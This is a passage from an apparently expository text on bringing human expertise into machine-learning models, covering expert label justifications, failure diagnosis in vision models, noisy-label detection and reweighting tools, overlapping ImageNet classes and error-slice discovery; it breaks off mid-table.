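- **Highlighting.** The expert marks the words that justify the label.
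- **Simplification.** The expert cuts the text down to the part that matters, such as "The cake was rich and moist".
- **Perturbation.** The expert edits the text so that the label no longer fits, for instance by changing a "kind" waiter to a "rude" one.
- **Highlighting by concept.** The expert marks words and assigns them to a concept, such as tasty food.
- **Concept annotation.** The expert separately marks the words for the topic ("cake") and for the description ("rich and moist").

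Twelve people with little or no knowledge of machine learning tried Ziva on restaurant reviews. Highlighting took them about 39 seconds per review, concept annotation 82, and simplification and perturbation about 107 each. Park and colleagues then gave the same task to 88 crowd workers. Those who highlighted words felt more successful than those who used simplification or concept annotation, but they also reported more stress than people using perturbation or either of the concept methods. Park and colleagues conclude that highlighting is also more mentally demanding, but their test found no significant difference in mental demand.

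Seven experienced data scientists then ranked the five kinds of output by how useful they would be. With five points for each first place, concept annotation scored 30 out of a possible 35. Plain highlighting came last with 12.5, even though it was quick and felt successful. Three of the seven said they would use the experts' concepts as features for a model.

Park and colleagues also built simple rule-based models from ten justified reviews and tested them on 2,000 others, half of them positive. The rules from highlighted words correctly identified 89% of the positive reviews but only 3% of the negative ones. Their overall accuracy was 46%, below the 50% they would have reached by calling every review positive. The rules from concept annotation correctly identified 25% of the positives and 11% of the negatives, and left most reviews unlabelled. Park and colleagues prefer the second result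 because it is more even across the two classes, which they take as a sign that the rules captured something about the task. Neither model would be of much use yet, though evenness may be a fair way to judge a first attempt from ten examples.

Restaurant reviews are also an easy test, because nearly everyone is an expert on them. The study doesn't show whether Ziva would work for a doctor explaining pneumonia, or whether it would do better than an hour of conversation.

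### How practitioners diagnose failures in vision models

Practitioners also rely on their own experience, which affects where they look for faults. In *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), 18 practitioners explained how they would handle an imaginary model that recognises rooms for blind people. They received its accuracy, confusion matrix and some sample photographs with planted faults. For example, the living rooms that the model mistook for bedrooms all contained a sofa that looked like a bed. The training photographs came from the web and showed smart, well-lit rooms, unlike the pictures a blind person might take at home.

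Most participants started with the most frequent errors. The experts among them then tried different architectures and settings, checked the class balance, and looked at the photographs last. One said that kitchens and dining rooms probably share a lot of furniture, which you can guess without looking at the photographs. People with less experience of vision models went to the data first because they knew more about data than about architectures. Some of them wrongly assumed that better data would fix any failure.

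The experts' order reflects tacit knowledge, and it probably saves time when the architecture or settings are at fault. But the experts often tried new designs without a particular hypothesis, and someone who works this way may retrain the model several times before noticing the sofas.

Once participants did look at the photographs, they came up with five kinds of hypothesis:

- The model uses an irrelevant feature, such as a sink to recognise a living room.
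- It hasn't learned enough features to recognise some rooms.
- It gives a feature too much or too little weight.
- Gaps in the training data have left it with blind spots, where it is confidently wrong.
- The photograph lacks something the model expects, such as a bed in a bedroom, or contains something misleading.

Only three of the 18 would have tested their hypothesis before acting on it. One of them, who suspected that the model associated kitchens with the colour white, would have covered everything that wasn't white to see whether the probability of "kitchen" went up. The others generally preferred to make a correction and see whether the model improved. This takes longer, because each attempt means retraining the model. It also gives weaker evidence, because adding bedroom photographs might raise accuracy even if the sofas hadn't caused the errors.

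Participants also overlooked faults that didn't show up in the accuracy figure. Three quarters of those with moderate or high experience discussed looking for hidden faults only when the interviewer prompted them. Just two, both experts, worried that real photographs might be darker or otherwise different from the training set. All 18 had learned to handle failures from colleagues, blog posts and their own projects rather than from a course, which may explain why their methods varied so much.

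Participants mentioned almost no explanation methods other than saliency maps, and how they read the maps varied with experience. Less experienced people looked at which objects the map marked. Some experts looked at its overall shape, and one took very small marked areas as a sign of overfitting. Participants disagreed about how much domain knowledge they needed. Some would have let domain experts or the client decide how many errors were acceptable. One noted that the difference between a kitchen and a dining room depends on the person and the culture.

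Since the model was imaginary, nobody could test or retrain it. In interviews of about an hour, people said what they would do, and some people might be more careful with a real model.

### Counting knowledge in bits

If experience spares a practitioner from trying hundreds of bad designs, we might be able to measure its contribution. In *An Analysis of Machine- and Human-Analytics in Classification*, Tam, Kothari and Chen (2016) proposed measuring it with information theory. They use "soft knowledge" to mean what a person brings to model building that the algorithm doesn't have.

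Tam and colleagues studied decision trees, models that classify an example by applying a series of tests to its features. An algorithm can choose the tests, or a person can choose them using a visualisation. They used parallel coordinates, in which each feature is a vertical axis and each example is a line that crosses every axis at the example's value for that feature.

In one project, decision trees sorted 68 videos of faces into anger, surprise, sadness and smiles, using 322 measurements per video. The C4.5 algorithm chose the highest-scoring measure of mouth width and put the dividing line close to the angry and surprised faces. The person chose another measure of mouth width, on which the sad faces formed a clearer cluster, and left more room around the dividing line. To recognise smiles, the person rejected a measure of eyebrow movement because one video had an extreme value. Such choices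 may improve accuracy on new videos even if they make no difference on the training set.

In a second project, the trees sorted 196 images into four types of chart. One person built three trees, and the algorithms C4.5 and CART built others from the same training data.

| Training data | C4.5 | CART | Person with views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the images | 68.3% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| 30% of the images | 62.5% | 66.2% | 69.1% |
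| 70%, then most bubble charts removed | 61.7% | 51.7% | 71.7% |

The person's lead was largest when the training data were scarce or unbalanced, which is where outside knowledge should help most. But the test sets were small. The percentages in the top row are consistent with a test set of about 60 images, so the person beat the algorithms there by one image. The person also used C4.5's scores to decide which features to look at first, so the comparison is between an algorithm alone and an algorithm with a person. Since all three experiments used the same 196 images, the person may also have remembered some test images from an earlier round.

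A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information. Suppose a practitioner has to choose a network's depth from 4 options, its filter size from 16 and its learning rate from 16. There are 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 possible designs, so choosing one supplies log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If experience only narrows the choice to 64 designs, it supplies log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits and leaves the other 6 to an automatic search. Similarly, choosing one of the 322 face measurements supplies about 8.3 bits.

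These figures are upper limits, because options are rarely equally likely. The general formula is Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. If practitioners chose one popular design half the time and split the other half evenly among the remaining 1,023, the choice would carry only about 6 bits on average. Tam and colleagues use log₂ N when they don't know the probabilities.

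Xing and colleagues apply the idea to the whole process of building a model. In principle, the search for a model begins with every possible program. Choosing a type of model rules out most of them, and choosing an architecture rules out many more. Each choice reduces the work of searching but can also exclude the best models, which is one reason people later change the architecture.

The number of bits doesn't measure how good a choice is. Picking one of the 1,024 designs at random also supplies 10 bits. Choosing whether asthma should raise or lower the predicted risk supplies at most one bit, yet it could determine whether a patient is admitted to hospital. The count also depends on which options someone thought to include, and it is the same whether the person's knowledge came from outside the data or from looking at the data.

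### Feeding the noise back in

A person who looks at the training data before giving advice may only repeat patterns already in the data. Suppose a model learns to recognise positive restaurant reviews from a small training set. The word "Tuesday" appears in four of the reviews, all positive, so the visualisation lists it as a promising word. The user decides that restaurants are probably quieter and friendlier on Tuesdays and marks the word as relevant. The software treats this as new evidence, although the user's judgement is based on the same four reviews.

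Suppose the odds that a word matters are even to begin with, and the training data raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%. A user who knows nothing about the word sees this estimate and repeats it. If the software treats the user's answer as independent evidence, it multiplies the two odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. The model is now more confident, although the user has added no knowledge. This is called double use of data, and it leads to overfitting.

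Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2018), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, proposed a remedy. Their software models users as combining what they see with what they already know in a simple, rational way, and works backwards from their answers to estimate what they knew beforehand. In the example, it would divide the user's 4 to 1 by the 4 to 1 on the screen and count the user as having added nothing. If the user had answered 8 to 1, it would count only the extra factor of two. This correction improved the model's predictions in a study where 48 participants judged how relevant words were to the sentiment of reviews.

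The correction depends on how people use the display. If someone ignores the screen and answers 4 to 1 from real experience, the software will wrongly discard the answer. Asking people for their opinion before they see the model's estimates avoids this problem, but then the display can't help them notice anything they hadn't already thought of. For instance, nobody would have thought to ask the doctors about chest pain if the graph hadn't looked wrong.

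## Correcting labels and the weight of training examples

A person who sees that a photograph shows a sweater can pass this knowledge to a model by correcting the photograph's label. But one label makes almost no difference in a training set of tens of thousands of images, and nobody has time to check them all. Tools for label correction therefore direct people to the labels that are probably wrong, and some also use each correction to adjust many other examples. The software usually looks for wrong labels with a model that has learned from them, so it risks the same circularity as the word "Tuesday" in the restaurant reviews.

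### Finding labels that are probably wrong

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many images share before they memorise the exceptions, and wrong labels are often exceptions. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting the labels at a rate of 40%. In one version of the test, accuracy peaked at 82.7%, then fell to 54.5% by the end of training as the network memorised the wrong labels.

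For part of the training, then, the model often prefers the true class of a mislabelled image to the class on its label. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many ways of detecting this. The simplest is to rank the images by their loss. Another is to compute a margin from the scores that the network produces before softmax:

margin = (highest score among the other classes) − (score of the labelled class)

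If an image labelled "T-shirt" scores 1.2 for T-shirt and 4.0 for jacket, the margin is 2.8. Any positive margin means the model gives another class a higher score than the labelled one. No method was best in every test, but one that averaged the predicted probabilities over all epochs before computing the margin was consistently among the best.

A popular alternative, confident learning, accounts for models being less confident about some classes than others. It sets a threshold for each class by averaging the probability that the model gives the class over all images with that label. Suppose the threshold for sweaters is 0.6. If an image labelled "knitwear" gets a probability of 0.7 for sweater and falls below the threshold for knitwear, the method counts it as a mislabelled sweater. People usually train several models for this, each on part of the data, so that no model scores an image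 it was trained on. Pickler and colleagues found that most other methods did better without this precaution.

The software can also compare an image with its neighbours, the images that a trained network represents by the most similar numbers. *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* (Xiang, Ye and colleagues, 2019) defines an image's outlier score as the fraction of its neighbours that have a different label. If eight of an image's ten neighbours have a different label, it scores 0.8.

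Both approaches have trouble detecting systematic errors. One down coat labelled "vest" stands out among correctly labelled coats, but if sellers call every sleeveless down coat a vest, the neighbouring images all have the same wrong label and the model learns the mistake. Both approaches also flag correctly labelled but unusual images, such as a peeled orange in a training set of whole ones, so someone still has to look at the flagged images.

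### Checking labels that a classifier contradicts

*Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (Bäuerle and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that uses a trained classifier to direct people to probable labelling errors, which they check and correct over several rounds. The tool gives each of three types of error its own score. One score picks out images for which the classifier confidently predicts a class other than the label. The approach depends on a classifier that has learned the classes, so it can't help much if the data set is too small or too noisy to train one.

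Many labelling tools don't show users where the model and the label disagree. Xing and colleagues surveyed 36 systems for working with labels and found that 22 displayed neither the true labels nor the predicted ones. They recommend always showing the model's predictions during labelling. That would make disagreements easier to notice, though it might also tempt people to copy the model's mistakes.

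Checking images one at a time becomes impractical when errors are common. The next two tools use clothing data with roughly 14,000 wrong labels, so a person's corrections have to affect images the person never looks at.

### How a weight changes the loss

One way to limit the damage from a suspect label is to make it count for less in training. Each example i gets a weight w_i, which is separate from the weights inside the network. If ℓ_i is the example's loss, the loss for the whole training set becomes

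L = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_nℓ_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

Take three photographs, the last of which has the wrong label:

| Photograph shows | Label | Probability of the labelled class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shawl | Shawl | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| T-shirt | T-shirt | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Sweater | Knitwear | 0.1 | 2.303 |

If all three examples have a weight of 1, the loss is (0.105 + 0.223 + 2.303) / 3 = 0.877, and the wrong label accounts for 88% of the total. If the sweater's weight drops to 0.1, the loss is (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.230) / 2.1 = 0.266, and the wrong label's share falls to 41%. The model's predictions are unchanged, so the lower loss doesn't mean it has improved. But each example's gradient is also multiplied by its weight, so the next training step will push the network much less towards calling this sweater knitwear.

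Changing weights can also correct a label, because an example's weight can be divided among several possible labels, such as 0.7 on "sweater" and 0.3 on "knitwear". If the model gives these classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the example's loss is 0.7 × 0.223 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.847. A full correction moves all the weight to "sweater", so the model can use the photograph to learn what sweaters look like. Setting the example's weight to zero would also remove the error, but the model would learn nothing from the photograph.

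Choosing the weights is the hard part, because a rule that reduced the weight of every example with a high loss would also suppress rare but correctly labelled ones. Both tools below therefore rely on a small set of examples whose labels are supposed to be right.

### Spreading trusted labels with DataDebugger

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) illustrates the idea with made-up records of students from Harry Potter's school, which give each student's magical ancestry, education, and whether the Ministry of Magic hired them. The Ministry discriminated against well-educated students from non-magical families, so a model trained on the records learns to do the same. An expert then adds two trusted students, with labels that depend only on education. Two examples are far too few to train a good model, but an algorithm called DUTI can use them to find possible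 errors in the old labels. It searches for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model trained on the corrected records classify the trusted students correctly, and flags the labels it changes.

DUTI looks for the new labels that minimise

(loss on trusted items) + (loss on training items with their new labels) + γ × (share of weight moved off the old labels)

Each term is an average, and a larger γ makes the algorithm less likely to change labels. The search is slow because every change to the labels also changes the trained model. Xiang and colleagues estimated that one step of the original algorithm would take over 100 hours for 10,000 images of digits. They cut the time to minutes by using a simpler classifier and several approximations.

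DataDebugger uses this faster version and lets a person choose the trusted items on a t-SNE map. The map first shows a sample of the images, coloured by label, and the user can zoom in to see more. Ordinary sampling would leave out most of the suspicious images, so DataDebugger favours those with high outlier scores. In a test with 10,000 clothing images, 32% of the outliers were still recognisable as outliers at the top level of the map, compared with 20% to 22% for other sampling methods. A user who didn't zoom in would still miss about two thirds of them.

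A machine-learning expert who had advised on the design tried DataDebugger on 37,497 photographs of clothes from shopping websites. The labels came from the sellers' descriptions, and only 61.73% were right. The expert started with 100 images that the software recommended, found 37 wrong labels among them and had the software spread the corrections. This changed 7,961 other labels, some of them wrongly. The software had relabelled one cluster of jackets as down coats, and when the expert zoomed in on the map, he found that the cluster contained no trusted items. He added 25, five that he picked himself and 20 that the software recommended. He rejected one recommended image labelled "knitwear" because all its neighbours belonged to other classes and the label might have spread to them.

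Xiang and colleagues then repeated the process with the same number of trusted items in each round, but let the software choose them all. The expert still checked their labels.

| Round | Trusted items so far | Correct labels, expert chooses with the map | Correct labels, software chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 61.73% | 61.73% |
| 1 | 100 | 69.14% | 68.93% |
| 2 | 189 | 71.28% | 70.11% |
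| 3 | 229 | 74.21% | 71.23% |
| 4 | 306 | 75.02% | 72.44% |

The two versions were nearly equal after the first round, when the software recommended the images in both. The difference appeared once the expert began picking out regions that needed attention, and ended at 2.6 points out of a total gain of 13.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking 306 labels and spreading them, which doesn't require a map, although the expert said that checking took longer without one. With only one person and one run of each version, the 2.6 points are a rough estimate. They also measure the share of correct labels, not the accuracy of a model trained on them.

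Spreading labels is riskier when most of them are already right. In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the algorithm used 300 trusted items. When 10% of the labels were wrong, it changed 875 labels, and 302 of these changes (35%) were mistaken. About 110 of the mistakes replaced a correct label. When 40% were wrong, it changed 3,914 labels, and only 20% of the changes were mistaken. The overall share of correct labels rose in both cases, but with a fairly clean data set it is worth checking the changes before accepting them.

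### Weighting the clothing images with Reweighter

DataDebugger users must give the exact label of every trusted item, which is tiring when there are 14 kinds of clothing. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents Reweighter, a tool that mostly avoids this. It leaves the training labels unchanged and adjusts how much each example counts.

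Reweighter works with a small set of validation images, which the software picks from the training set because their labels are probably right. For each training image j and validation image i, it computes an influence g_ij. This is positive if training on image j would improve the model's prediction for image i, and negative if it would make the prediction worse. The training image's weight is then

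w_j = v₁g₁j + v₂g₂j + … + v_m g_mj

where v_i is the weight of validation image i. Suppose a correctly labelled sweater has influences of +0.4 and +0.3 on two correctly labelled validation images. A third validation image is a sweater labelled "knitwear", and the influence on it is −1.0. If all three validation images have a weight of 1, the good training image gets −0.3 and looks harmful. Without the mislabelled validation image, it would get +0.7. So a few errors among the validation images can distort the weights of thousands of training images. These images also steer the training directly, which means that they can't serve as an independent check on the model.

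The software first tries to fix such problems automatically by adjusting the validation weights. It aims to give positive weights to training images with high-confidence labels and negative weights to those with low-confidence labels, while keeping each class's share of the total similar. A view then shows groups of validation images linked to the training images they affect. Triangles mark training images whose weight conflicts with the confidence in their label.

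Yang and colleagues tested Reweighter on the same clothing photographs, with 36,000 for training, 140 for validation and 1,497 for testing. About 38.3% of the labels were wrong.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All training images weighted equally | 57.8% |
| Existing automatic method | 70.5% |
| Yang and colleagues' automatic method | 71.9% |
| After the expert's first adjustments | 72.7% |
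| After all the expert's adjustments | 75.4% |

The expert began with 20 validation images that had unusually low weights. Some were sweaters labelled "knitwear" and others were knitwear labelled "sweater" (the two classes overlap). He corrected nine labels, increased the weights of the other 11 images, and marked the labels of 49 training images as good or bad. The weights of many training images then fell sharply, and when he inspected these images he found 12 more with wrong labels. The software had missed them because it had assigned high confidence to their labels and given them positive weights, so nothing looked inconsistent. He then found similar problems with jackets, vests and dresses. In all, he corrected 22 validation labels and verified 132 training images.

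The automatic methods contributed 14.1 points of the total improvement and the expert contributed 3.5. The expert's contribution is large for 154 judgements about a training set of 36,000 images, but it amounts to only about 52 more correctly classified test images, few enough that chance could have affected the result. The model also received extra training after each set of adjustments, which may explain some of the gain.

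Four experts then used both Reweighter and DataDebugger on the clothing images. Two started with one tool and two with the other, and accuracy was 71.9% at the start in every case. These are their averages:

| | DataDebugger | Reweighter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels given | 297 | 23 |
| Training images verified as good or bad | 0 | 156 |
| Time | 1.49 hours | 0.57 hours |
| Final accuracy | 74.9% | 75.4% |

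The experts made fewer judgements with Reweighter and spent less time on each, about 12 seconds compared with 18. It is easier to see that a label is wrong than to decide which of 14 labels is right, and Reweighter often lets people judge a group of images together. In one cluster, an expert could reject 18 images with a single click, even though the images belonged to four classes.

All four experts knew both tools, but they had also helped to develop Reweighter, and Yang and colleagues based its design on interviews with them. They may have been unusually good at using it. The comparison shows that Reweighter can save time for people who know it well, but newcomers might save less.

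### A doctor looks at retinal scans

Telling medical images apart takes a domain expert, whereas almost anyone can learn to tell a jacket from a vest. In another case study, Yang and colleagues used 17,000 retinal scans for training and 3,000 for testing. Each scan was either normal or showed abnormal blood vessel growth (CNV), swelling caused by diabetes (DME), or deposits called drusen. The training set was unbalanced, with 10,000 normal scans but only 1,000 each of DME and drusen.

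Yang and colleagues added the label noise artificially by training a classifier on 20 labelled scans per class and using its predictions, many of them wrong, as labels for the rest. Reweighter's automatic method reached 65.2% on these data, up from 53.0% with equal weights. A machine-learning expert who had helped develop the tool then worked through the views with an eye doctor.

Two validation scans labelled "normal" had very low weights. The expert noticed a dark chamber in the middle of both, and the doctor recognised it as a typical sign of DME. The doctor also identified DME in two scans labelled "drusen". The expert corrected these four labels and marked nine training scans as mislabelled, which raised accuracy to 66.1%.

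The view also showed four CNV scans that had negative weights even though their labels were probably right. The doctor explained that they showed a detached layer of the retina next to a small pocket of fluid, which is typical of CNV. None of the validation scans for CNV had this symptom, so the software could not detect that such scans were useful. The expert added two of the four to the validation set, and accuracy rose to 68.1%. More than two thirds of the improvement came from filling this gap in the validation set, which a search for wrong labels would not have found.

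The case is a good example of how medical knowledge can enter a model, but it is less convincing as evidence of what would happen in a hospital. A doctor may find a weak classifier's mistakes easier to spot than other doctors' mistakes. The final accuracy was also low. The automatic method reached 83.4% on the same scans with the original labels, so the doctor and the expert recovered only about a sixth of the accuracy lost to the added noise.

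### Whether automatic methods have closed the gap

The clothing photographs came from Clothing1M, a collection of about a million images that researchers still use to test automatic methods. Lin and colleagues' method learns to correct labels from a limited set of images that people have already checked. It repeats these steps during training:

1. One part of the network learns to predict the noisy labels as they stand, mistakes included.
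2. The software runs this part on the checked images to estimate how each would probably have been mislabelled.
3. A small correction network learns to get from these simulated wrong labels, together with the network's internal activations, to the true labels.
4. The software applies the correction network to the whole training set. It averages the result with earlier corrections and the original labels, so that one bad round can't do too much harm, and continues training.

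On Clothing1M, this method reached 80.23%, compared with 69.21% for ordinary training. With a tenth of the checked images, it still reached 78.17%. Methods without checked images do much worse. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) presents two loss functions that are less sensitive to wrong labels, and the better one reached 69.97%.

Lin and colleagues' results are higher than Reweighter's 75.4%, but they used far more training images, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The results do suggest that interactive views are no longer necessary for a large improvement on these data. Human knowledge is still necessary, since the gap of about ten points between the recent methods depends largely on labels that people checked. It is still unclear whether a person who chose the images through a view could get the same result with fewer of them. DataDebugger's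 experiment suggests a modest advantage, but it dates from 2019 and used a much weaker correction algorithm.

Software has also become good at ranking suspect labels, at least on easy data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares confident learning with a new audit that needs only the trained model and 5,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, both methods rank a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one at least 95% of the time. Estimating how many labels are wrong is harder. On a version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the true error rate was 41.3%, but confident learning estimated 34.7% and the audit 19.2%. A practitioner who trusted the audit's estimate might stop checking with more than half of the errors uncorrected.

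Detection also depends on most of the labels being right, because the model used to check them was trained on them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a collection of 400,000 documents in which errors are too frequent for detection to work. Nobody had specified where one category ended and the next began, so the same errors recur throughout the training, validation and test sets. A model trained on these labels learns the mistaken convention and predicts it with high confidence, so confident learning treats the wrong labels as correct. The audit therefore relied on people reading the documents to establish how many labels were wrong.

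## Changing the classes, examples and inputs a model learns from

Correcting a label works only if exactly one label is right. When two classes overlap, practitioners can keep relabelling images without removing the errors, so they have to change the classes themselves. They can also change which examples the model learns from and which facts about each example it receives.

### Classes that overlap

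The main ImageNet competition used 1,000 classes, picked largely at random from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Alsallakh and colleagues used the confusion matrix in Blocks to look for faults in this list. They hid the cells with fewer than ten errors and inspected the remaining cells far from the diagonal. Many of these errors were between classes that WordNet treats as unrelated, and the choice of classes was often the cause.

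| Fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Duplicate classes | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses, dark glasses"; bassinet and cradle |
| One class inside another | Bolete and mushroom; coffee mug and cup |
| One class part of another | Wing and airplane; monitor and desktop computer |
| Similar meanings | Bookstore and library; gas mask and oxygen mask |
| Abstract class | Groom, often confused with suit |

These faults affect about 50 classes, or 5% of the total. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, and a model that can't tell two identical classes apart will get about 50 of their 100 photographs wrong. If all 50 affected classes were exact duplicates, an otherwise perfect model would have an error rate of 2.5%. The faults probably add less error than that, because many of the classes only partly overlap.

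Alsallakh and colleagues think the faults went largely unnoticed because researchers compared models by top-5 error. Under this measure, a prediction is correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses, so a model that ranks "sunglass" first and "sunglasses" second makes no error.

Duplicate classes can simply be merged, while a photograph of an airplane's wing may need two labels. Alsallakh and colleagues expected a network to learn sharper features from classes that don't overlap, but they did not retrain one to test this. Merging two classes makes the task easier and raises accuracy even if the network has learned nothing new. A fair comparison would therefore merge the same classes in the old model's predictions before scoring them.

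People can also change their definition of a class while labelling. Someone collecting pages about cats may not have decided at first whether lions count, and may change their mind after seeing a few. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times.

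Amershi's remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort examples into groups such as "lions" or "cat posters" within the main categories. If they later change the definition of a main category, they can move a whole group at once. In an experiment, people who used it revised more labels and labelled more consistently. These results are about the labels and don't show whether a model trained on them would be more accurate.

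### Grey and rotated photographs

Even a well-defined class can have a narrow set of examples. If nearly all the lifeboats in the training set are orange, a network can recognise them by colour and learn little about their shape. To look for such weaknesses, Alsallakh and colleagues converted ImageNet's validation photographs to greyscale and ran them through GoogLeNet, which was trained on colour images. In another test, they rotated the photographs by 90 degrees.

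| Test | Large drops in accuracy | Little or no drop |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Dishes (67%), fruits (60%), vegetables (43%) | Wheeled vehicles (3%), seats (0%) |
| Rotated | Vehicles (55%), buildings (50%), hoofed mammals (45%) | Invertebrates (4%) |

The network recognised most kinds of manufactured object well without colour, but its accuracy fell by 84% on lifeboats and 58% on tennis balls, which each had a particular colour in the training photographs. Wheeled vehicles came in many colours, so the network had to recognise them in other ways. Variety in the training set also mattered for rotation, as it showed invertebrates at all angles but hoofed mammals mostly in one pose.

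Visualising what the filters respond to helps explain the drops. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the four detectors most relevant to strawberries responded to red things, dotted things, bumpy things, and roughly triangular natural objects. Neither grey photographs nor photographs of unripe strawberries activated the red detector, so the network often misclassified both.

The results suggest adding examples that vary in the property the network relies on too much. Alsallakh and colleagues proposed adding grey copies of images in the affected classes, or more photographs in other colours. Rotated copies would be the equivalent for buildings and mammals. The researchers did not retrain a network with any of these changes, so the study doesn't show whether they correct the weakness.

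A large drop isn't always a fault, either. Colour is a good way to recognise a green snake, and few people need a model to recognise a building on its side. Whether a weakness matters depends on the photographs the model will be used on, which a domain expert may know better than the person who trained it.

### Finding slices that nobody has named

Turning photographs grey can only reveal a problem with colour, so someone has to suspect colour first. Slice discovery looks for groups of errors without being told what they have in common. It usually works like this:

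1. The software converts each image in a held-out set into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
2. It clusters the images by their embeddings and by how the model did on them, so that similar-looking errors tend to end up together.
3. It ranks the clusters by how badly the model does on them.
4. A person looks at the most typical images in each of the worst clusters and describes what they share, such as "broccoli on pizza".
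5. The practitioner collects or generates more images that fit the description, adds them to the training set and retrains the model.

The method in *Domino* (2022) takes its embeddings from CLIP, a separate network that gives similar embeddings to a photograph and a sentence describing it. Another method, PlaneSpot, uses the confidence of the model under test and the activations in its last hidden layer. PlaneSpot ranks clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster of 10 images with 8 errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, while a cluster of 100 with 40 errors scores 0.4 × 40 = 16 and ranks higher.

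Researchers often test these methods on models with a known weak slice. But a trained model may also have other weak slices, so a method that misses the known one may still have found a real problem. *Domino* therefore also uses simulated predictions, in which the errors outside the known slice are random. Neither kind of test shows whether a person looking at a cluster will describe it correctly.

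Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study covered five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied 20 slices, and another 20 consisted of randomly chosen errors. Each student saw 12 slices without knowing where they came from, and three students saw each slice. For each slice, the student looked at 20 images, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, and marked the images that matched.

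The researchers then searched for other photographs that fitted each description and measured

gap = (accuracy on the object in general) − (accuracy on the described group)

They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Images that matched the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
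|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices looked as coherent as Domino's but led to far fewer correct descriptions.

Coherence was a poor guide in general. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, the description was still wrong 40% of the time, about the same as the 39% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot slices together.

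Suppose, for example, that a model detects 83% of all giraffes and also 83 of 100 giraffes standing by a fence, so fences make no difference. A slice discovery method that favours errors might pick out the 17 it missed and three that it found. Anyone looking at these 20 photographs would conclude that the model has trouble with fences, because they all show a fence and the model found only 15% of the giraffes. A practitioner who then collected more photographs of giraffes by fences would be wasting time. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also look for photographs that contradict a description, such as ones in which the model detected a giraffe by a fence.

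The students often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. People with more knowledge of the subject might agree more often, but Johnson and colleagues see disagreement as useful because a team could test several explanations.

The accuracy figures are estimates. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for matching photographs, and it tended to return ones that were easy for the model. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. They reduced this bias by comparing each group with other photographs that CLIP had found. They also tried different search methods and thresholds, and their main findings held.

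### Tagging the images first

Newer methods reverse the order and describe the images before looking for slices. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) use a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as pose, surroundings or lighting. They chose these three categories after interviewing engineers and analysing common errors. The software tags every image and measures the model's accuracy for each combination of tags.

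This avoids the problem with the giraffes if the tags are correct. The slice "giraffe by a fence" would contain all 100 photographs, including the 83 on which the model succeeded. The slice also has a name from the start, so nobody has to guess what its images share.

The large number of combinations makes the search difficult. With 20 attributes and four possible tags for each, there are 1,140 ways to choose three attributes and 64 ways to tag each choice, which makes 72,960 slices. HiBug2 saves time by dropping any slice with fewer than ten images and all more specific versions of that slice, since adding a tag can never make a slice larger. Chen and colleagues report that their algorithm was 510 times faster than checking every combination.

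Searching so many slices also produces false alarms. If a model gets 70% of images right regardless of their tags, it will get four or fewer right in about 5% of ten-image slices, so around 47 of 1,000 such slices would look like serious weaknesses by chance. A practitioner should check a small slice on new images before trying to repair it, even if its name sounds plausible.

### When repairing one slice harms another

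*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a model that recognised blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, but did badly on blond men. Adding more blond men to the training set improved the model more than adding random portraits, especially on the group with the lowest accuracy. Existing annotations made the right portraits easy to find, which is rarely the case in practice.

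Developers can also repair a slice without new images. *GH-ESD* (2025) reports that a detector performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person. The researchers scored the existing training examples by how well they matched this description, then retrained the detector with more emphasis on the ones that matched. This significantly improved bicycle detection.

But a repair changes the weights the model uses for all its predictions. If a practitioner adds 1,000 images of peeled oranges to the training set, the model may become more likely to predict "orange" for other objects too, including bell peppers. Johnson and colleagues warn that efforts to improve a model on one group may make it worse on others.

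The overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Take an invented test on 1,000 photographs, 40 of which show peeled oranges:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
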